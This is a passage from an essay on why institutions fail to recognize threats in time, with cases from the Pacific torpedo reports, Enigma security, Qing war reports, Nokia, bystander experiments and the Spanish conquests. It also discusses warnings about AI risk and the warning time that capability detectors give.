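Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that accurate signals are always somewhere in the intelligence system before a major failure, yet such failures are inevitable. The table above helps explain this. As long as the two curves overlap, any threshold that keeps false alarms to a manageable number will miss some real threats. Hindsight also explains part of the paradox, since a service that receives thousands of reports will usually find a few that fit whatever happened. But Betts's argument rules out only a perfect record. A service that caught 90 of the 100 real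 threats instead of 80, with no more false alarms, would still fail regularly but would be far more useful.

### What American intelligence noticed between the wars

Thomas Mahnken's *Uncovering Ways of War* (2002) examines how well intelligence services recognized new military capabilities, not whether they predicted the date of an attack. Mahnken, a professor of strategy at the US Naval War College, used archival records to assess how well American Army and Navy intelligence understood nine military innovations in Japan, Germany and Britain from 1918 to 1941. The results were mixed, according to Forest's summary in *A Balanced View of Military Intelligence during the Interwar Years* (2003).

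American observers followed German and British armoured forces well enough to influence the doctrine and organization of American tank units. Reports on Japanese landings in China influenced the design of American landing craft. Capable attachés with friends in the German armed forces learned some of Germany's closely held secrets. But the services never understood German air doctrine or German work on ballistic and cruise missiles well, and they did worst on Japan.

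Mahnken found that intelligence services were more inclined to monitor established weapons than to search for new ones, and more inclined to notice small changes to weapons proven in war than to study ideas untested in combat. They also recognized an innovation more easily when their own armed forces were exploring it than when those forces had ignored or rejected it. The British rocket experts who knew only cordite closely fit this last pattern.

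All nine of these innovations were real, so the cases can show what American intelligence caught and missed, but not how often it believed in things that did not exist. *Blinded by the Rising Sun?* (Pyke 2016), a thesis based largely on the reports of American attachés in Tokyo, discusses several supposedly reliable reports of Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons with 11-inch guns. One British report included a sketch and called the ship a "pocket battleship", after the German type. No such ships existed or were even on the drawing board, but analysts accepted the reports, which described a familiar kind of ship, during the same years in which they were rejecting a real torpedo. Pyke writes that the United States ordered six large cruisers of the Alaska class in response, and that Japan then ordered six of its own to match them. The two reports he cites date from 1941, after the American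 order of September 1940, so earlier rumours must have prompted it.

### The torpedo that Washington dismissed

The Type 93 torpedo, which American historians later named the Long Lance, burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of compressed air. Air is mostly nitrogen, which does nothing for combustion, so replacing it allowed a longer range and a bigger warhead. It also removed most of the trail of bubbles that reveals a torpedo. The Type 93 could run about 22,000 yards at nearly 50 knots, while the American destroyers' Mark 15 could run 15,000 yards at 26 knots.

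Oxygen reacts violently with oil and grease, and both the British and American navies had given up on using it in torpedoes. The Tides of History (2019), a history blog, recounts that a Japanese naval delegation visited the Whitehead torpedo works in 1927 and came away with the mistaken belief that the British were working on an oxygen torpedo. Japan had abandoned its own experiments after repeated failures, but this false alarm helped prompt it to try again. Its engineers removed every trace of oil from the oxygen lines, started the engine on ordinary air and fed in the oxygen afterwards. The Japanese navy adopted the torpedo in 1935.

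American attachés tried to learn about Japanese torpedoes throughout these years. According to Pyke, they visited Japan's main torpedo school in March 1937 and asked whether the navy was considering anything wider than the usual 21 inches. Their hosts said a larger torpedo would be too cumbersome for destroyers, and hurriedly showed them a 21-inch model. The Americans believed this, although Japanese ships had carried 24-inch torpedoes since the early 1920s.

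In 1940 the naval attaché, Henri Smith-Hutton, met an informant at a Tokyo tennis club who was due to visit a destroyer with his school. Smith-Hutton taught him how to judge a torpedo's diameter by eye. After the visit, the informant estimated the diameter at up to 25 inches and said a Japanese torpedoman had boasted that the weapons ran on oxygen alone. Smith-Hutton reported this to Washington on 22 April. He could not verify such reports, but he thought it significant that so many sources described 24-inch torpedoes.

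According to Cox's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (2017), a history for the US Navy, naval intelligence passed the information to the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's own torpedoes. The bureau dismissed it because its experts believed that Japan could not have built a better torpedo than theirs and that compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use. The Tides of History, following the historian John Prados, reports that Smith-Hutton never got a reply, but both accounts may be true.

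That same month the attaché reported that the Mogami-class cruisers, nominally armed with 6-inch guns, now carried 8-inch ones. The bureau rejected this report too, because it thought the ships could not bear the weight. This was reasonable, since it was publicly known that the *Mogami*'s welded hull had buckled on its trials in 1935. But the Japanese had since rebuilt the class with rivets, so the bureau's evidence was out of date. The Navy learned the truth from photographs of a burning cruiser after the Battle of Midway in 1942.

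The danger of oxygen was a fair objection to the torpedo reports. Japan itself needed more than a decade to develop the torpedo and suffered several accidental explosions. But the bureau considered only whether the reports were true, and a navy also has to decide what to do while it is unsure. Even at a one-in-five chance that the reports were true, a precaution would have been worthwhile if being surprised did more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary precaution. Frequent changes of course at night would have spoiled the gunners' aim, but telling captains that they might be in range at ten miles would have had almost no drawback.

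In the battles around Guadalcanal in 1942, American commanders often held a steady course while their ships fired, believing they were out of torpedo range. Type 93 torpedoes sank seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and the abandoned carrier *Hornet* during the war and killed more than 3,100 American sailors, by Cox's count. Naval intelligence acknowledged the 24-inch torpedo only in April 1943, three years after Smith-Hutton's report.

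These defeats had causes besides the torpedo. Washington had received good reports since 1934 on how hard the Japanese trained for night attacks, yet Pyke finds no American exercise between the wars that practised a night battle between light forces. Mahnken (2011), in *Asymmetric Warfare at Sea*, notes that the US Navy lost all but one of the major engagements off Guadalcanal even though it had radar. Only about one Japanese torpedo in seventeen hit its target, less than half the rate that Japanese planners are thought to have hoped for. The gap decided individual battles but not the outcome of the war. Pyke argues that the larger American judgement, that Japan lacked the industry to win a long war, was correct and mattered more. He also blames Japanese secrecy more than racism for the errors, because secrecy left analysts to fall back on their preconceptions. That is a persuasive explanation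 of what the attachés missed, but it cannot excuse how the bureau treated the information they did find.

### An unexpected bomb and a familiar missile

The American system that detected the first Soviet atomic bomb succeeded despite 111 earlier false alarms because an alert didn't commit anyone to expensive action. Aircraft could collect more samples, and laboratories could analyse them. If an alarm has a 7.5% chance of being true, and a second, independent test of equal accuracy is also positive, the chance rises to 39%.

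The CIA's estimators had no comparable test for Soviet uranium, and the way they reported their uncertainty made it easy to ignore. A single most probable date, such as their mid-1953, is suitable when being surprised early is no worse than preparing too soon. But a government that feared an early bomb needed to know how likely one was in each year, and what to do about, say, a one-in-ten chance.

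The Soviet bomb test of 1949 left American analysts little better prepared for the next Soviet advance. Fourteen months later, MiG-15 jets flown by Soviet pilots attacked UN aircraft over Korea, and within a year they had forced American bombers to stop daytime raids. The military historian Con Crane writes that no one had thought the Soviet Union and its allies capable of building such a plane. Explanations given at later congressional hearings included captured German scientists and imported British engines.

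In 1973, Israel's intelligence services focused mainly on Egypt and Syria and had ample evidence that the two countries were about to attack. The prevailing theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike Israeli air bases, and analysts explained the troop movements as an exercise. Bar describes how American intelligence accepted that explanation and passed it back to Israel, where it seemed to confirm the original view even though it was not an independent judgement.

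A false alarm in May 1973 had made things worse. The Israeli command thought an attack was more likely then than it did in October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. The political scientist Michael Handel told Betts that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and that he therefore failed to sway his colleagues when he was right. Elazar would have looked just as wrong in May if Egypt had planned an attack and called it off.

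The Israelis also misjudged a weapon they knew about. Before the war, Israeli intelligence had described the Sagger, a Soviet wire-guided anti-tank missile, to the army. But few officers had thought through what would happen if infantry carried large numbers of Saggers across the Suez Canal, alongside short-range rocket launchers. Israeli armour relied on fast charges with little infantry or artillery, a method that had worked in 1967. Starting on 6 October, Egyptian infantry broke up those charges and destroyed many tanks, though the missiles accounted for only some of the losses.

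The danger came from the combination of Egyptian numbers and Israeli tactics, so an accurate report on the Sagger could not have warned of it, though a realistic exercise might have. The operator had to guide the missile for up to 25 seconds, and once Israeli troops understood this, they learned to spoil his aim with artillery and machine-gun fire.

### An office for the contrary view

After the war Israeli military intelligence set up a small office to argue against its own conclusions. It was nicknamed *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The government also encouraged rival agencies to challenge each other. Bar, a former senior officer in Israeli intelligence, recalls that much of the competition may have been a bid for politicians' attention, but thinks it improved the debate. The contrarians would propose a hypothesis, even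 a far-fetched one, and list the signs that would appear if it were coming true.

Betts doubted devil's advocacy from the start, classing it among the remedies that are either impractical or create new problems. Signal detection theory explains one weakness. An office whose duty is to disagree will argue for danger whenever its colleagues see none. Its dissent is equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the dissent alone should not change anyone's mind. Leaders who have read many such memoranda have reason to discount the next. The office can still be useful if it raises a hypothesis nobody had listed or finds evidence others overlooked, but a busy leader has to read the argument closely enough to notice.

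After 1973, Israelis also proposed appointing a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister and strengthening the foreign ministry's research department. Betts points out that the United States already had equivalents, and American intelligence had failed to predict the same war. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Americans had adopted Israel's reading of the evidence, so their institutions were not properly tested.

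On 7 October 2023, fifty years and a day after the Egyptian and Syrian attack, Hamas launched a surprise attack on Israel from Gaza, even though the contrarian office still existed. Israeli officers had held a Hamas plan for a similar assault for more than a year but had judged it beyond the group's abilities. Bar considers Israel's detailed knowledge of Hamas and Hezbollah almost without precedent, citing how quickly Israel went on the offensive, but that knowledge did not produce an adequate early warning.

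Israel had an official dissenter, competing agencies and a copy of the enemy's plan, and was still surprised. A devil's advocate had no new hypothesis to offer the officers, because they had already read a description of the attack and did not believe that Hamas could carry it out. One failure cannot measure how well the remedy works, however, since attacks that it helped to deter or forestall may have left no trace.

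## How bad news is softened, withheld or left for others to raise

The Israeli officers who dismissed the Hamas plan had read it themselves, but leaders usually get their evidence secondhand. The people who pass it on have jobs, reputations and sometimes lives to protect. For example, a general who has lost a battle may be the only person in a position to report it.

### Victory reports from Guangzhou

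China's Qing dynasty lost the First Opium War (1839 to 1842) to Britain. *Mao Haijian and the Beginning of the End of Dynastic China* (Lawson, 2018) introduces a translated excerpt from the historian Mao Haijian's account of the war, which compares what happened at the southern port of Guangzhou with what the emperor heard about it.

In May 1841 British forces surrounded Guangzhou. Yishan, the general in charge of defeating them, agreed to pay them six million yuan to leave. On 26 May, while his troops were flying the white flag, he sent the Daoguang emperor a list of victories from the previous three days, including a steamship sunk and a three-masted warship burned. He ended the report by cursing Chinese traitors for helping the enemy, which gave him a way to admit to something worse later. The emperor wrote "very good" and "heartening" on the report.

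He did so on 4 June. In this version, traitors had helped the British seize the batteries north of the city. The British leaders then came to the walls, took off their hats, threw down their weapons and begged the general to pass on their plea for trade. The report presented the ransom as money that the authorities had advanced to cover Chinese merchants' debts to the British. Daoguang received the report on 18 June and believed it. It made him give up his hope of crushing the enemy, but he thought he was being merciful to foreigners whom his army had already "disciplined". He let trade resume, and on 28 July he ordered reinforcements home from the coast, partly to save money.

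The emperor learned that the war was not over when the British attacked again, taking the port of Xiamen on 26 August. The fighting continued for another year. In 1842 he was still telling officials to ask British prisoners how large their country was and whether a land route connected it to China's Central Asian territories.

Yishan was not unusual. According to the South China Morning Post's *False accounting sparks war words*, Mao found in the imperial archives that officials persistently sent false reports, often describing defeats as victories. One commander at Guangzhou, who had just lost several forts to the British, claimed to have killed 446 of them.

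Lawson explains that the commanders lied because the court knew little about British weapons and blamed defeats on cowardice or incompetence, and negligence carried the death penalty. Suppose the court thought there was a 2% chance that the British were far stronger and a 20% chance that any given general was incompetent, and that either would lead to defeat. After one honest report of a defeat, incompetence would still be about ten times as likely as British strength, so the court might execute the general and learn little. But if three generals in different places honestly reported defeats, British strength would be about two and a half times as likely as all three being incompetent. Honest reports could have changed the court's mind only if several commanders had sent them, and the first to do so risked execution.

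The court's rewards made this worse. Mao judges that Lin Zexu and Qishan, who had been in charge at Guangzhou earlier, were honest about most of the important things. By the summer of 1841 Lin was under sentence of exile and Qishan was awaiting a trial that would end in a death sentence. Yishan received gifts and a commendation, and he recommended 554 people for promotions and honours, including most of the officials in Guangzhou. A second opinion from the city would therefore have come from someone with a stake in Yishan's account.

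The emperor needed information from people who had nothing to lose by telling the truth. Officials in Japan, who had no defeat to explain, took the same war as a warning. He could also have stopped punishing honest reports, and American aviation offers some evidence that this helps. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for those who do. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, but it is much harder to tell how many accidents it has prevented. The protection also doesn't extend to accidents, so a similar rule would not have covered a general who had lost a city.

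### Nokia's phone was always two months away

At the end of 2007 Nokia, the Finnish phone maker, sold half the world's smartphones. Apple, which had launched the iPhone that June, had about 5% of the market. By 2010 Nokia's share had fallen to about a third, and the company had only just released a high-end touchscreen phone to match the iPhone. The explanation in *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews, conducted between late 2012 and early 2014, with Nokia's top managers, middle managers and engineers and with outside experts.

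Nokia's leaders had good specifications for the iPhone about a year before its launch, and they learned from an internal review that their biggest weakness was the lack of touchscreen products. The chief executive forwarded the message with the words "Please take action on this." One top manager recalled that his hair stood on end when he learned that the phone would run an extension of Apple's computer software.

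A company can miss a capability gap by overrating itself as well as by underrating a rival. Nokia's top managers believed that its operating system, Symbian, and the planned replacement, MeeGo, were in much better shape than they were. Symbian was old and hard to modify, and MeeGo was years away.

Vuori and Huy trace this belief to fear at two levels. Top managers feared Apple, Google and the next quarter's results, so they demanded new phones at a pace that one of them later called "insane". But they didn't tell their subordinates how serious the threat was, because they worried that admitting Symbian's weakness would hurt sales and morale. Middle managers therefore had little fear of the iPhone, and some dismissed it as a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the latest radio technology.

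Middle managers feared their superiors. The chairman, who had been chief executive until 2006, was known for shouting at people in front of their colleagues. One executive vice president pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off. A manager who noticed an impossible deadline in a meeting said his heart raced at the thought of objecting, so he kept quiet. Others described moving points on a chart to make progress look better and hiding poor results from user tests. A software executive who said the schedule was impossible lost some of his responsibilities, because somebody else always promised to meet it.

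Most of the top managers had no real expertise in software, so they couldn't check these promises. One recalled that products arrived a year or two late, though people always said they were one or two months from completion. A six-month repair never looks worthwhile on a product due in two months, so at every meeting the sensible decision, given the information available, was to press on. Nokia could have made the repair several times during two years of such meetings.

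The interviewees knew the outcome, and middle managers had an obvious reason to blame frightening bosses. Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels about the same events and collected documents from the period, including a 2007 consultant's report that identified a lack of courage at Nokia. They also showed their explanation to 23 interviewees, and 21 agreed with it. They sent a summary to 331 former managers, but only 37 replied, 34 of whom confirmed the main findings. Agreement among people who took part is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, and managers who disagreed may not have replied.

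Fear cannot be the whole explanation either. Vuori and Huy mention that Steve Jobs frightened people at Apple too, but that he understood the product too well for them to mislead him easily. Samsung, the one established phone maker that did well in these years, used Google's Android software instead of relying on its own. Nokia might have lost even with honest managers if it had still insisted on building its own operating system. But honest reports would have shown its top managers sooner how much that choice was hurting the company.

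Speaking up bravely was not enough to get the news through. One software leader, who had earned millions and had less to fear, told top managers plainly what he thought, and they sidelined him. In this case, someone at the top who could pick up a prototype and see what was missing would probably have helped more than courage.

In *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making*, Vuori and Huy (2022) went on to study how Nokia left the phone business and concentrated on network equipment. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018), a summary of the research, reports that the board enforced new rules for conversations with top managers, had them work up many options instead of one, and pushed them to look at data that conflicted with their instincts. The conclusions rest on 120 interviews, but they concern one company, and by then everybody could see that the phones were failing,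 which makes it easier to talk openly.

The evidence from hospitals is somewhat better. In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, a researcher on organizations, compared eight hospital units and found that those where nurses felt able to discuss mistakes recorded more medication errors, most likely because nurses there hid fewer of them. The study was small and did not assign openness at random, but it suggests that a leader should be suspicious of a department that never reports a problem.

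### The cipher that passed every review

Germany's armed forces protected most of their secret radio traffic in the Second World War with Enigma, a machine that scrambled each letter through rotating wheels and a plugboard. The receiver needed a machine with the same settings to read a message. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on Polish work, were reading German air force messages from early 1940 and later much of the army's and navy's traffic. Ratcliff, in *Delusions of Intelligence*, a history based largely on declassified archives, describes how German intelligence repeatedly investigated possible leaks and each time concluded that the enemy could not be reading Enigma regularly.

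The first warning came in 1939, when the Germans found decrypted copies of their own messages after conquering Poland. *Der Fall WICHER*, an article by Meyer that the US National Security Agency later declassified, reconstructs their response. Their experts found a real weakness in how operators told each other the starting position for a message, and corrected it in 1940. They also realized that exploiting the weakness would have required a special machine or a long job on punched-card equipment, but they doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble, when in fact the Poles had built the machine.

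When the British captured the submarine U-570 in 1941, the German naval staff reviewed its cipher again. It assumed that an enemy who had not seized any of the system's main parts intact would need a great deal of trial and error, with "little probability of success". According to an account published by the Naval Submarine League, the German navy kept sending messages that the British could read in London by the next afternoon.

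The German navy received its strongest warning in August 1943, from an informant in the US Navy Department who revealed that the Americans had been reading the orders to German submarines for several months. Earlier that month, Meyer writes, Allied forces had turned up at all the submarines' meeting points at sea. The navy's security officials replied that continuous reading was out of the question, according to *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the report. They conceded that the enemy might have recovered cipher material from a sunken submarine, and ordered crews to change their settings with a secret keyword.

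That precaution would have made sense only against someone who had stolen the day's settings. Such a person would need to try just 8 wheel orders and 26 versions of the plugboard to find the altered settings. The Allies were working without captured settings, so they faced 336 wheel orders and about 140 million million plugboards, with or without the keyword.

By July 1944 a report from the German navy's signal security staff had conceded that an enemy with an extraordinary amount of machinery could solve the naval Enigma. The Allies had been running such machines for years. The German staff could imagine one but were not planning to build it, because the question did not seem worth the effort.

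Ratcliff's article *Search for Security* finds that German naval investigators put most of the blame for losses on Allied superiority in radar and other location technology. This explanation was plausible because the Allies were good at locating targets and took care to make that look like the cause. A commander could act on a decrypted message only if he had a second source, such as a prisoner's statement or a radio bearing, to serve as a cover story. After the battleship *Bismarck* was lost in 1941, the Germans suspected loose talk and secret agents. The pattern of losses alone therefore could not have shown whether the Allies were reading German messages.

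The German investigators could have tested their cipher machine directly by giving a team of codebreakers a few weeks of real German messages, without the settings, and telling them to read as much as they could. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), the American army's postwar study, found that the German reviews were purely theoretical and never used actual traffic. German experts had correctly listed most of the machine's weaknesses. But because they never tried to break real messages, they didn't discover how much a determined enemy could learn from the traffic itself, such as which phrases operators repeated.

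Heinz Bonatz, who had run the German navy's codebreaking service, was still defending Enigma's security in 1970. He argued that the Allies would have boasted about breaking it, and that his service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it read. But the Germans could not read the high-grade British and American systems that carried such secrets, so the lack of signs was not evidence that Enigma was secure.

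According to Meyer, the Germans did have suspicions about Enigma. The army's experts were warier than the navy's, and by 1944 the Germans were behaving as if the enemy could read it. They barred users from sending top secret information over Enigma, moved traffic to cables and couriers, and divided Enigma traffic among more and more settings. Yet they mostly blamed traitors and captured documents, and they put off the changes to the machine that would have shut the codebreakers out. Secrecy within the German forces also kept people from putting the evidence together. Meyer writes that the armed forces' central cipher office did not know about the agent's warning from Washington, and the navy apparently did not know about the evidence found in Poland, although naval representatives attended some later interrogations of Polish prisoners. Ratcliff puts more weight on such organizational failures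 than on any technical flaw.

Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein did something close to the missing test. In 1944 the German navy told him to study Enigma's security, and within a few months he had a method for recovering the settings from a guessed passage of the original text. The passage was 25 letters long according to the American study and 50 according to Meyer. The American study also says that ten ordinary punched-card sorters could have checked one guess in a day. Frowein received a medal, and the navy ordered changes to the wheels, but too late to matter.

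His success is good evidence that the navy could have found the problem years earlier. The T-52, a German enciphering teleprinter, is further evidence. The Germans withdrew its early models after their own studies revealed weaknesses, and in 1946 American experts knew of no way to break the replacements. The Allies regularly did such testing. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (Times Higher Education, 2007), a review of Ratcliff's book, they set up teams to attack their own ciphers and look for operators' mistakes. Some AI companies now let independent evaluators probe their models for a similar reason. The Allied record is weaker evidence that testing works than it looks, because the Germans thought the best American machine unbreakable and put little effort into attacking it. The British navy also changed its codes only reluctantly, after finding in 1942–43 that the Germans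 were reading them.

### Waiting for somebody else to move

Some of Nokia's software managers knew they would miss a deadline and said nothing, because they expected another unit to miss it first. They could then ask for six more weeks without taking the blame. People can also withhold bad news when no superior is watching and they have nothing to gain by withholding it.

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley demonstrated this in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to an interview and left them in a waiting room to fill in a questionnaire. After a few minutes, smoke began to enter through a small wall vent. They waited six minutes to see whether anyone would leave to report it.

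| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | Someone in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups. Someone did in 3 of the 8 groups. Eight groups are too few to give a precise rate, but even a generous estimate puts the true figure no higher than about 75%. By the end, the smoke was thick enough to blur vision and make people cough. Students sitting with the actors rubbed their eyes, waved the smoke away and went on with the questionnaire.

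Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not a fire, not that they had been too embarrassed to report it. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley argued that people faced with an ambiguous sign try to look calm while they check how others are reacting. Everyone then sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

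Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled the research on bystanders in 2011 and found that other people's presence inhibited helping less when the emergency was clearly dangerous. This fits the explanation, since people have less reason to check how others are reacting when the danger is unmistakable. It also suggests that the smoke experiment applies best to signs that people can still explain away.

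In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, built an argument on the experiment. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky points out that smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than a fire alarm, because most alarms are false or part of a drill, yet people leave more readily for the alarm. He thinks the alarm's main use is to let everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so that nobody looks foolish for getting up.

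Yudkowsky argues that no clear signal will make concern about AGI respectable in time. Experts have often thought an achievement was far off shortly before it happened, sometimes including the people who achieved it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. At a conference where prominent researchers agreed that AGI was distant, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two answered. He reasons that if experts cannot say what the last safe milestone looks like, they will not agree that they have passed it, and people who wait for concern to become respectable will wait too long.

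Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She accepts that people in groups can suppress one another's alarm but doubts that a single public signal usually gets them to act. She considers real fire alarms a poor model because people often ignore them until they smell smoke or see others leave. Concern about climate change and other large dangers has grown without any one event making it acceptable. Evidence accumulated, some people acted early, and others then found it easier to follow. She also questions how much of the students' inaction came from fear of embarrassment, since seeing two companions stay calm is some evidence that there is no fire.

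The remedy depends on why people keep quiet. They need permission to speak if they are afraid of looking foolish, but if they are taking one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, it would help more to ask each of them separately, before they have seen how the others react. In the smoke experiment, students who sat alone were much more likely to report the smoke. A single dissenter can help in either case. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often agreed with a unanimous group that had plainly misjudged the length of a line. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group's mistakes only about a quarter as often.

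Events since then have supported Grace's view that concern could become respectable. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people would call the release of ChatGPT six months earlier an alarm, but it was not the unmistakable sign that Yudkowsky had in mind. He has a stronger case on timing, because the signatories agreed that it was acceptable to worry, but their statement did not name any development that should make them stop and act.

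## When the gap grows faster than the incumbent can respond

An incumbent that accepts it is in danger still needs time to respond. Recognition comes too late when a response would take longer than the time left before the outcome is certain. If the gap widens quickly enough, even an incumbent with honest reports and an open mind can recognize the danger too late.

### How much warning a detector gives

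Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a known level, and the incumbent sets a detector to go off at some fraction of that level. If the capability keeps doubling at a steady rate, then:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ detector level) − delay before anyone checks the detector

A detector set at a tenth of the danger level goes off about 3.3 doublings before that level is reached, because log₂(10) is about 3.3. The table compares two doubling times that evaluators have reported for the length of software task AI models can complete.

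| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| Warning if someone watches constantly | 23 months | 12 months |
| Least warning if someone checks once a year | 11 months | None |

In the worst case, the capability passes the detector's level the day after a yearly review. By the next review, the slower-growing capability is at a third of the danger level and the faster-growing one has reached it. With the same detector and review schedule, an incumbent that needs six months to respond would have enough time in the slower case but not in the faster one.

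Checking every three months would give at least nine months' warning of the faster capability. The incumbent could also set the detector to go off at a lower level. To guarantee a year's warning from yearly reviews, that level would have to be about an eleventh of the danger level for the slower capability and a hundredth for the faster one. But a detector set at a hundredth will raise more false alarms, because many capabilities that reach that level never become dangerous.

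Real incumbents seldom know the danger level. If it is half what they assumed, they lose one doubling time of warning. They also may not know how long their response will take. Changing a tactic may take weeks, while winning over a hostile neighbour may take years. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru show how much that difference can matter.

### Mexico, 1517 to 1521

The Mexica, usually called the Aztecs, ruled several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) says all sources agree that their ruler, Moctezuma, had the coast watched after a Spanish ship was first sighted in 1517. When Hernán Cortés landed near today's Veracruz in April 1519 with about 500 men, Moctezuma sent court painters to record the numbers of men, boats and "deer", meaning horses. Messengers then reported on the Spaniards from every town along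 their route. The reports Moctezuma received seem to have been accurate, unlike those of the Qing emperor's generals, who invented victories.

Moctezuma had much less to compare the Spaniards with. The Spanish friar Diego Durán later recorded that Moctezuma asked priests and sages from across the kingdom to search their books for the strangers, and they found nothing. Only one man helped, by describing the Spaniards' power and warning that the first explorers had come to scout a route, so others would return. Educated Europeans, by contrast, had been able to read a printed collection of reports on the Americas since 1511.

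Moctezuma offered the Spaniards yearly tribute if they would turn back, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. By the time they neared the capital, he knew that they won battles in the open. Townsend thinks this is why he let them in that November. He might have crushed them by numbers, but only with enormous losses near his capital, and neighbouring peoples accepted Mexica rule partly because it kept the peace. If she is right, he had recognized the gap but could not risk the obvious response.

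Her reading rests on what Moctezuma did, because nobody recorded his reasoning reliably. The letters of Cortés are the only documents certainly written at the time by a witness, and he needed to justify to his king an expedition he had launched without permission. The earliest surviving accounts by the Mexica date from the 1540s.

In April 1520 a larger Spanish force under Pánfilo de Narváez landed to arrest Cortés. Cortés went to the coast and won over most of the newcomers, but the men he had left in Tenochtitlan massacred people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. The Mexica drove the Spaniards out around the start of July, killing 400 to 600 of them and at least a thousand of their allies from Tlaxcala, a rival state.

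That was probably the last good chance to destroy the expedition. Seven ships brought men and supplies in the middle of 1520, and three more arrived early the next year. On 28 April 1521 Cortés counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and about 700 other foot soldiers, more than he had landed with. The siege began in May, and the city surrendered in August. The outcome may not have been certain until that summer, since many of his allies left him for a time during the siege, after the Mexica captured and sacrificed forty Spaniards.

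The Mexica adapted quickly where they could. They made extra-long spears to fight horsemen, and their canoe crews learned to zigzag too fast for the Spaniards to aim guns at them. They lured two Spanish boats into shallow water and captured them. When they took a cannon, they realized they had neither the ammunition nor the skill to use it, and sank it in the lake. But they could not learn to make steel or gunpowder in two years, or undo the resentment of neighbours they had fought for generations. Moctezuma offered a year's tax relief to towns that stayed loyal, but the Spaniards burned towns that received his envoys.

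### Peru, 1532 to 1536

*Conquest of the Incas* (Lakeman, 2025) puts the population of the Inca empire at 8 to 10 million, of whom only about 100,000 were ethnic Incas. In 1532 the empire's new ruler, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother Huascar in a civil war, and Francisco Pizarro was marching inland with 168 Spaniards.

Atahualpa knew the Spaniards were coming. When they met in the town of Cajamarca on 16 November, he told their priest, "I know well how you have behaved on the road", and complained that they had taken cloth from his storehouses, according to HistoryCentral's *Capture of an Inca King*. He had also watched Hernando de Soto, one of their best riders, show off his horse, an episode that Peña (2014) examines in *[G]ente es esta de que no se puede tomar entendimiento*. Yet he came into the town square with a ceremonial bodyguard that was unprepared for a fight. The Spaniards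 fired their guns, charged out of the surrounding buildings on horseback, seized him and massacred his attendants.

In World History Encyclopedia's interview *The Last Days of the Incas*, Kim MacQuarrie, who wrote a history of the conquest, suggests that Atahualpa was probably curious. The attackers didn't fully understand what they had done either. According to Portal (2019), a University of Texas magazine, capturing a nobleman for ransom was an old Iberian custom, and Pizarro's men did not at first think they had conquered an empire.

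For months the Spaniards gave orders through their prisoner, Atahualpa. They killed him in 1533 and entered Cuzco, the capital, that November, a year after Cajamarca. They then ruled through Manco Inca, a young prince who found them useful against Atahualpa's generals. In 1536 Pizarro's brother Hernando let Manco leave the city. Hernando soon admitted his mistake, according to HistoryNet, and sent 70 horsemen to look for him, but by then Manco was gathering an army.

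Manco's forces fought very differently from Atahualpa's. They trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges and rolled boulders down on them, wiping out four. At the fortress of Ollantaytambo they flooded the plain to slow the horses. They also captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, as R. Alan Covey relates in *Inca Apocalypse*. Dyck (2024) reviews the book in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*.

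These methods didn't win back Cuzco. Cartwright's *The Siege of Cusco in 1536-7* (2022) describes the Spanish cavalry there as "all but invincible", and the Spanish held the city until reinforcements came from across the Americas. Manco withdrew to the mountain city of Vilcabamba. TheCollector's *The Inca Empire* dates the sacking of Vilcabamba to 1539 and Manco's murder to 1544, though resistance lasted until 1572.

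The Incas therefore took three and a half years to mount a large, well-adapted campaign, but they had lost the capital after one year. Slow learning explains only part of the delay, because Manco spent much of that time on the Spaniards' side and had no reason to work out how to beat them. By the time he saw them as his main enemy, they held the capital and could call for help by sea.

### A precedent for takeover?

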